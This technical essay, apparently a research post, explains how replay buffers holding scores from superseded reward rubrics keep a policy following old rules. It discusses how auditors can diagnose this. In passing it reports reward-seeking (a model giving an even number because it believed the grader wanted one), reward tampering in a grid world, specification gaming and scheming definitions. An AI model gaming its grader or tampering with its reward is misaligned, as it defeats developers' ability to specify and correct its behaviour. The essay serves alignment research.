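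Neural networks can take much longer because many algorithms compute the second term with a slow-moving copy of the network. In *PEBBLE*, this copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the main network after every second training update. If the main network always fits its targets perfectly, each move multiplies the worst-case error by

1 − 0.005 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.99995

The error then takes about 13,900 moves, or 27,700 training updates, to halve. On Quadruped-walk, a new reward model arrives every 20,000 steps. With one training update per step, 61% of the slowest-fading error would remain when the next version arrived.

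Yet with 1,400 comparisons, *PEBBLE* performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. This may be because successive reward models were similar, or because the remaining errors had little effect on which action looked best. Neither explanation would necessarily hold after a large revision to the reward model.

### When the policy keeps a running total

The policy can hold on to an old reward even if the Q-values are correct. Some algorithms limit each update by penalising the distance between the new policy and the previous one. With the KL divergence as the measure of distance and λ as the strength of the penalty, the best new policy is

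π_new(a | s) = π_previous(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each update multiplies the previous policy by another factor. After k updates, starting from equal probabilities for all actions, the policy is

π(a | s) = exp([Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_k(s, a)] / λ) / Z(s)

so it depends on the sum of all past Q-values. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, show that such a penalty implicitly averages Q-values. This is normally an advantage, because errors in the separate estimates average out instead of accumulating. But Q-values from an abandoned reward version stay in the sum too.

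Suppose the research assistant goes through 800 updates under the first grapefruit rubric and 200 under the second. About 80% of the sum comes from the old rubric, even if the developers have emptied the buffer. The first rubric favours pasting by 0.3 per update, or 240 over 800 updates, and the second favours the summary by 0.5 per update, or 100 over 200. Pasting is still ahead by 140, so with λ = 10 the assistant is about a million times as likely to paste as to summarise.

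The summary catches up after 480 updates under the second rubric. At that point the old rubric accounts for 800 of 1,280 updates, or 62.5%. The flip point is the same for a mixed buffer, but there it is a version's share of the records rather than of the updates.

The calculation assumes that the penalty's strength stays constant, that the policy is a lookup table, and that the algorithm solves every update exactly. It also assumes that the Q-values switch to the new rubric at once and are accurate for both answers, including the one the assistant almost never gives. In a real run, an assistant that had nearly stopped writing summaries would rarely receive the new, higher scores for them, so the change could take much longer. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own assumptions fail for neural networks.

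If the penalty's strength varies, the average of past Q-values weights some updates more than others. *Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) uses a weighted average of this kind. In the grapefruit example, reducing λ to a quarter of its old value when the rubric changes would make each new update count four times as much as an old one. After 200 new updates, the old rubric's share would then be 50% instead of 80%.

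An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, makes old Q-values fade. If the bonus has strength τ, each update first raises the previous policy to the power λ / (λ + τ). With a power of 0.99, the old rubric's share is 13% after 200 new updates.

A penalty for moving away from a *fixed* reference policy does not build up in this way. Zhao and colleagues' solution contains only the reference policy and the current reward, so the old reward no longer affects the policy once training has converged on the new one.

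The old reward can still count, however, if developers replace the reference policy with the current policy during the run. Suppose they do this after training converges on the first rubric, and training then converges on the second. The final policy is proportional to π_ref exp(η[R₁ + R₂]), where π_ref is the original reference policy, so both rubrics have equal weight. With η = 10 and an original reference policy that pastes half the time, the assistant pastes 12% of the time, compared with 0.7% if the developers had kept the original reference.

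Developers could also keep the running total in the buffer, where they can edit it. *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) stores each action with an estimate of its advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action. A network learns the mean of the stored estimates, and a fixed formula turns its predictions into a policy. Old estimates count as much as new ones, but developers could delete them and refit the network to remove their influence on the mean. The separate network that estimates advantages could still carry errors from the old reward for a while. The method outperformed PPO, a standard algorithm, on six of eight robot tasks and eight of twelve Atari games, so storing the history this way need not hurt performance.

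### Clearing the buffer or keeping less of it

Developers can't always rescore old records, for example if the rewards came from people who are no longer available. In that case, developers can delete the records or use a small buffer, where new records soon replace old ones.

Denker and Gepperth (2025), in *Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, tested buffers of different sizes on a sequence of five tasks, each 5,000 steps long, in which one reward reversed. A simulated robot with a camera approached coloured cubes. At first it lost points for hitting a red cube, but two tasks later it earned 10 points for hitting one that looked the same. The best possible score was about 8 under the old rule and 18 under the new one.

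| Buffer size | New rule, after training on it | New rule, one task later | Old rule, after training on the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.11 | 17.22 | −1.35 |
| 5,000 | 17.33 | 17.37 | −1.20 |
| 15,000 | 12.91 | 15.38 | 2.99 |
| 50,000 | 8.70 | 10.95 | 8.93 |

The two small buffers had lost all their records from the old rule by the first measurement, and the robot had learned the new rule almost perfectly. The network had trained on the old rule, but whatever remained of it in the Q-values did little harm. This fits the earlier calculation, because an episode lasted at most 30 steps.

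With the largest buffer, the robot still behaved much as the old rule required. Training had run for only 15,000 steps at the first measurement, so both larger buffers should still have held every record. The difference between their scores, 12.91 and 8.70, is therefore probably due to chance, since each score averages only three runs. With prioritised replay, the two buffers ranked in the opposite order.

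Averaging would also produce intermediate scores here. About half of the red-cube records came from each rule. Hitting the cube earned 10 points under the new rule and seems to have lost about 9 under the old one, so its average reward was close to zero and gave little incentive for either behaviour.

The cube's mass changed along with the reward, and the robot could move the cube only under the new rule, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reward change. Denker and Gepperth also propose a method that replaces the large buffer, but the scores they print for it are identical to those for ordinary replay with the three smaller buffers. This looks like an error, so those scores can't show whether the method works.

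The case for deletion is stronger when the dynamics change, because old records then give the wrong consequences for an action, which rescoring can't correct. In their robot experiments, Yang and colleagues tried clearing the buffer once, when a walking robot's actuators permanently lost half their strength. The average return was 425, compared with 220 for keeping every record and 288 for always training on the newest 10,000. The cleared buffer probably did best because it could grow to about 45,000 records, all from the new dynamics. When the actuators kept switching between full and half strength, clearing the buffer once lowered the return from 487 to 312.

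The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. After one actuator failed, training on recent records raised the return by 172 with DreamerV3, the study's main algorithm, but by only 8 with TD-MPC2, with a standard error of 15. TD-MPC2 was already doing well with the full buffer, so it had little room to improve.

These results probably overstate the value of deletion when only the reward changes. In that case, the old records are still correct about what each action leads to, and relabelling keeps that information. In the LoCA experiments, clearing the buffer made the learners forget rewards that had not changed.

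An algorithm can also keep all its records and change how often it draws each one. On four changing robot tasks, *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* reports an improvement of 11.54% over the best existing replay methods. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, studied an agent that explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. When it drew records uniformly, the agent took ten times as long to touch the ball as when the ball had been there from the start. Their method more often draws records that the agent's model of the world has trained on least or predicts worst, and it increased contact with the ball more than sixfold.

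After a reward change, that rule could make the algorithm draw outdated records more often, unless the developers had relabelled them first. The model's prediction error includes its error in predicting rewards, so its error on the outdated records grows as it learns the new scores.

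## Which reward is then the specified objective, and can behaviour reveal it?

When the auditor finds the research assistant still pasting at step 1,300, does the assistant have the goal that its training specified? That could mean any of three questions:

1. What did the developers ask for?
2. What did training push the policy towards?
3. What does the policy pursue?

With a single fixed reward, the objective that the developers specify is nearly the same as the one that the algorithm trains on. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a guide from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies so that the system can learn the task, and what the system does. A mixed buffer splits the second level in two, because the developers' current rubric differs from the scores that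 the algorithm trains on.

### Five candidates

The table applies five possible definitions of the specified objective to the grapefruit question. As before, 75% of the records come from the first rubric, and that share is 93% among pasted answers and 27% among summaries.

| Candidate | Pasting | Own summary | Is pasting right at step 1,300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version now in force | 0.3 | 0.8 | No |
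| Average weighted by version share | 0.75 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Effective reward with local shares | 0.86 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Whole sequence of versions | 0.9, then 0.3 | 0.6, then 0.8 | Only until step 1,200 |
| What the designers meant throughout | No score | No score | Probably never |

The *version now in force* answers the first question, because the developers would point to it if asked what the assistant should do. But at step 1,201 the policy has hardly trained on it, so a failure by this standard may be weak evidence about how well the training works.

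Lookup-table Q-learning optimises the *share-weighted average* under the six conditions, and this average lets an auditor predict behaviour from the rubrics and one number. Its weakness as a specification is that nobody chose the weights. A larger buffer would keep old records for longer and so change the "specified" objective, even though the developers still wanted the same thing.

The *effective reward with local shares* answers the second question better, because it still works when the shares differ between actions. In the earlier example, where both versions reward A more but the average reward in the buffer is higher for B, it is the only one of the three candidates that explains why the policy takes B. Its drawback is that a policy that has fully optimised its effective reward can never count as having the wrong objective. After some nonlinear training steps, there may also be no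 single reward that describes the result.

The *whole sequence* of reward versions keeps information that an average discards. Brown and Young found that when two successive targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change which objects an agent preferred at the end. A list of rewards and shares without dates would leave out that order. However, the sequence doesn't determine whether a policy that does well on the first version is better than one that does well on the second, so it is more useful as a history of the training than as a standard for judging the policy.

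*What the designers meant* matters most. Presumably the developers never wanted pasted passages, and the first rubric failed to exclude them. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Pasting at step 1,000 fits that description. Pasting at step 1,300 fits it only if the old scores still count as part of the specification, since the literal rubric now forbids pasting. But intentions are often unwritten and can change. If the developers were happy with pasting until a publisher complained, they had no single intention throughout.

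The reward version in force, cited with its date, seems the best default for judging a policy. The effective reward is better for explaining how the policy came to behave as it does.

### How the literature defines the term

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, defines the "specified goal" as roughly what training rewards, including what it would reward in other situations if the reward process stayed the same. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and would do so in those other situations too, then collecting gold coins is the specified goal.

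This definition assumes a fixed reward process, so with a mixed buffer the specified goal depends on what one holds fixed. If it is the current grader, the goal is to do well on the second rubric, but if it is the whole training system, including the buffer, the goal is closer to the effective reward. Carlsmith's text gives some support to both readings. He uses "reward" loosely for whatever feedback the training process uses to calculate updates, which would include a stored score of 0.9. But he also describes the reward process as starting with the observation and evaluation of the model's behaviour, which sounds more like the grader. In a footnote, Carlsmith doubts that any single, privileged specified goal would survive much scrutiny, because the goal depends on where one draws the boundary of the reward process.

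In another footnote, Carlsmith considers a reward process that changes. A model trained in 2023 might learn to do what the 2023 process would reward and still do so in 2024, or it might learn to do whatever the process in use at the time will reward. Carlsmith thinks the first is less likely, because training in 2024 would push against a model that still followed the 2023 process. Replay weakens this argument because some updates still reward the old behaviour while the 2023 scores remain in the buffer. Above the flip point, these updates outweigh updates from the 2024 scores.

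In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study when an agent would have reason to interfere with its own reward function. They give each time step its own *implemented* reward function, which may change, and add an *intended* reward function, which stays the same. One of their remedies is *current-RF (reward function) optimisation*, in which the agent evaluates its plans using its current reward function, even for events that will happen after that function changes.

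Their example is a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects this. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best behaviour depends on the kind of agent:

- A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
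- A current-RF agent that takes into account how a new reward function would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks.
- A current-RF agent that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

A learner with a mixed buffer is different from all three. Leaving out discounting, and writing R_t for the version in force at time t, a learner at time k can value the future situations s in three ways:

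| Learner | Value of a plan |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | R_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) + R_{k+2}(s_{k+2}) + … |
| Current-RF agent | R_k(s_{k+1}) + R_k(s_{k+2}) + … |
| Mixed buffer, if averaging holds | R̄(s_{k+1}) + R̄(s_{k+2}) + … |

Here R̄ is an average over reward versions up to time k. The standard agent uses future reward functions, the current-RF agent uses the present one, and the mixed buffer uses mostly past ones. Relabelling the buffer moves a learner from the mixed-buffer row to the current-RF row. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while they act and leave training on previously collected data for later work.

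They also describe agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. On this view, reward versions should not be weighted by their number of records. If the developers dropped the first rubric because it was mistaken, 7,500 scores from it provide no more evidence about what the developers want than the rubric itself does.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even an auditor who has settled on a definition of the specified objective can't determine the reward from the policy's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, has faced this problem from the start. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim write the condition for a policy to be optimal as a set of linear inequalities on the reward. Infinitely many rewards satisfy these inequalities, including any constant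 reward, since every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much remains open. Suppose an auditor knows every optimal action in every situation. To build another reward that fits, choose any number Ψ(s) for each situation, with zero at the end of a run. Then give each optimal action the reward

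Ψ(s) − γ × (expected Ψ of the next situation)

and give every other action anything lower. For example, suppose the assistant searches and then writes a summary, with γ = 0.9. Choose Ψ = 0 at the start and Ψ = 5 after the search. Searching now earns 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5, the summary earns 5, pasting earns anything below 5 and an immediate answer earns anything below 0. This reward heavily penalises searching, yet the best policy is the same as before.

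An auditor who sees only what the policy does can rule out even fewer reward functions. Rewards in situations the policy never visits could have almost any value that doesn't make those situations worth visiting.

The auditor's task is easier if the reward versions are already known and only their weights are in question. If a greedy policy pastes on the grapefruit question, the first rubric's weight is above 62.5%. Suppose that on another question the first rubric favours pasting by 0.1 and the second favours the summary by 0.4, so the flip point is 80%. If the assistant summarises there, the weight is between 62.5% and 80%. More questions with different flip points would narrow the range, but any weight inside it would produce the same observed choices. Questions on which both rubrics prefer the same answer don't narrow the range.

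But behaviour can show that no single weight fits. If the assistant summarised on the grapefruit question and pasted on the other one, the weight would have to be both below 62.5% and above 80%. In that case, either the local shares differ between the two questions or the policy is not maximising an average.

A policy that chooses partly at random reveals more, because its probabilities depend on how much the rewards differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that for two standard models of such a policy, the remaining ambiguity is mostly potential-based shaping. But the auditor has to know how random the policy is. For example, suppose the KL-penalised policy from earlier has a reference policy that pastes half the time. With equal weights on the two rubrics, the summary scores 0.1 higher than pasting, and at η = 10 the assistant pastes 27% of the time. With the second rubric alone, the summary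 scores 0.5 higher, and at η = 2 the assistant also pastes 27% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know η can't tell whether the old rubric has half the weight or none.

Averaging over the rewards that might explain a behaviour can produce a reward that doesn't explain it. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where the rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action usually moves right, and the other always returns to the left end. The best policy always tries to move right. They inferred a distribution over the two end rewards from examples of this policy and took the mean. Under that mean reward, the best action at the left end was to stay there instead of trying to move right.

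The learned Q-values are more informative than behaviour. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that if rewards depend only on the situation and action, and the auditor knows how the environment works, the Q-values determine the reward exactly. It is each Q-value minus the discounted value of what comes next. If a fully trained table gives 0.859 for pasting and 0.745 for the summary, with nothing after either, the auditor can solve for the first rubric's local shares:

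(0.859 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 93%

(0.8 − 0.745) / (0.8 − 0.6) = 27%

This recovers what training pushed towards only if the learner has converged and the reward versions are known. GRPO doesn't learn Q-values, so a language model trained with it has no such table to read.

### What the policy pursues

Knowing the effective reward doesn't settle the third question. *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent can earn plenty of reward in training without being one. The essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, and not Q-learning. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* argues that developers can't simply give an agent a goal, because the agent mostly has to learn it from feedback. A rubric measures success,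 but the policy may learn to aim at something else that scores well on it.

In the gold-coin example, coins were the only gold objects in training, so a model that learned to pursue coins behaves the same there as one that learned to pursue gold things. Carlsmith suggests telling them apart by placing the model where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, while keeping the same reward process. The model that pursues coins still goes for the coins, while the one that pursues gold things takes the cupcakes.

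The policy may instead pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a model at OpenAI. A user asked it for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

To measure this tendency, they train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite; in the other, the preferences are swapped. The *grader gap* is how much more often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it. Across checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning progressed.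 As a check, they tried the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. For one style, its gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

If the research assistant had this tendency, changing its beliefs about the rubric could stop the pasting without any change to the buffer. The assistant would also be hard to distinguish from one that had adopted the second rubric's standards, because both would write summaries until the next revision. Then the assistant with this tendency would switch as soon as it learned of the change, while the other would need retraining.

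### Diagnosing a policy that follows an old rule

Suppose that by step 5,000 the assistant writes its own summaries on most topics but still pastes on medical questions. There are at least three possible causes:

- *Old records.* The buffer still holds enough old scores to make pasting look better on these questions.
- *A lasting trace.* The stored scores now favour summaries, but the network's parameters still carry the preference it learned earlier.
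- *Wrong generalisation.* The assistant learned a rule that agrees with the current rubric on the questions in the buffer but not on the auditor's questions. For example, it might copy the source whenever the wording is technical.

To tell them apart, the developers need to have labelled each record with its reward version and collection step, and kept everything needed to score it again with the judge. They also need a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

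1. *Rescore some medical answers with the current rubric.* If pasted answers still beat summaries, the rule isn't superseded on these questions, and the rubric needs fixing.

2. *Count the local shares.* Suppose 10% of all 10,000 records are old. At that share, pasting averages 0.36 and the summary 0.78, so old records look harmless. But few medical questions have come up since the change, and 400 of the 500 medical records are old. If the share is 80% for both kinds of answer, pasting averages 0.78 and the summary 0.64, and old records are enough to explain the behaviour. At a local share of 40%, plain averaging would favour the summary and the auditor would have to look elsewhere, including at the nonlinear steps in the algorithm.

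3. *Test the questions in the buffer and new ones separately.* A rule that generalised wrongly should show up mainly on new questions.

4. *Continue training two copies of the assistant*, one on the stored scores and one on a rescored buffer, for the same number of updates. The first copy is a control, because extra training might stop the pasting anyway.

5. *Retrain from scratch on the rescored buffer*, starting from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

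| Cause | Medical questions in the buffer | After more training on rescored records | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | Pastes | Stops | Stops |
| Lasting trace | Pastes, or only on new questions | Continues, at least for a while | Stops |
| Wrong generalisation | Summarises | Still pastes on new questions | Still pastes on new questions |

The second row overlaps with both of the others. As in Brown and Young's mazes, an old preference can persist without old records and show up in new situations. A trace can therefore look like wrong generalisation until the developers retrain from scratch. A trace that fades quickly during step 4 can also look like the effect of old records. Old Q-values may take thousands of updates to fade, so the speed of the change is some evidence, but not proof.

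Retraining has weaknesses too, since the original model may already have had a habit of pasting. Rescoring leaves the old mix of answers in the buffer, so it would be better to collect fresh answers under the current rubric as well. More than one new run is also needed. If training from scratch led to the wrong rule half the time, a single run would have an even chance of pointing to the wrong cause, but the chance that five runs would all avoid the rule is only about 3%.

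If the tests point to wrong generalisation, the auditor can vary one feature at a time, as in the cupcake test. If the assistant pastes on technical questions about engines but not on plainly worded questions about medicine, it has probably learned a rule about technical wording. The developers could use Højmark and colleagues' method with documents about pasting to check whether the assistant is instead following an outdated belief about the grader.

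No published study appears to have run this full comparison on a buffer with several reward versions, so the expected results in the table are inferences from the separate experiments described earlier.

### What this means for claims about a policy's goal

A claim that the assistant lacks the specified goal is incomplete unless it names a reward version and a date. Carlsmith calls a model that pursues the specified goal a "training saint", and one that pursues some other goal without aiming at reward a "misgeneralized non-training-gamer". If the old records explain the pasting, the same assistant could be a training saint when judged by its effective reward and a misgeneralized non-training-gamer when judged by the current rubric.

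The difference affects what developers should do. In goal misgeneralisation, the training rewards are usually right, and the natural remedy is more varied training questions. But if 80% of the medical scores came from a rubric that favoured pasting, the assistant learned what those scores rewarded, and the developers should rescore the records. More varied questions might not help if their scores were also out of date.

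It would be more useful to say, for example, that at step 5,000 the assistant follows the second rubric except on medical questions, where 80% of its training scores came from the first rubric. Others can check each part of that claim without deciding which reward was the specified objective.

Claims that a policy *has* the specified goal need at least as much care. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that very different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and radically different outcomes in deployment. An assistant that summarises on every test question may have adopted the second rubric's standards. It may instead be following an average of the rubrics in which the first has too little weight to change the answer on any question tested, or doing whatever it thinks the current grader wants. To support the claim, developers would need test questions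 on which these explanations predict different answers.
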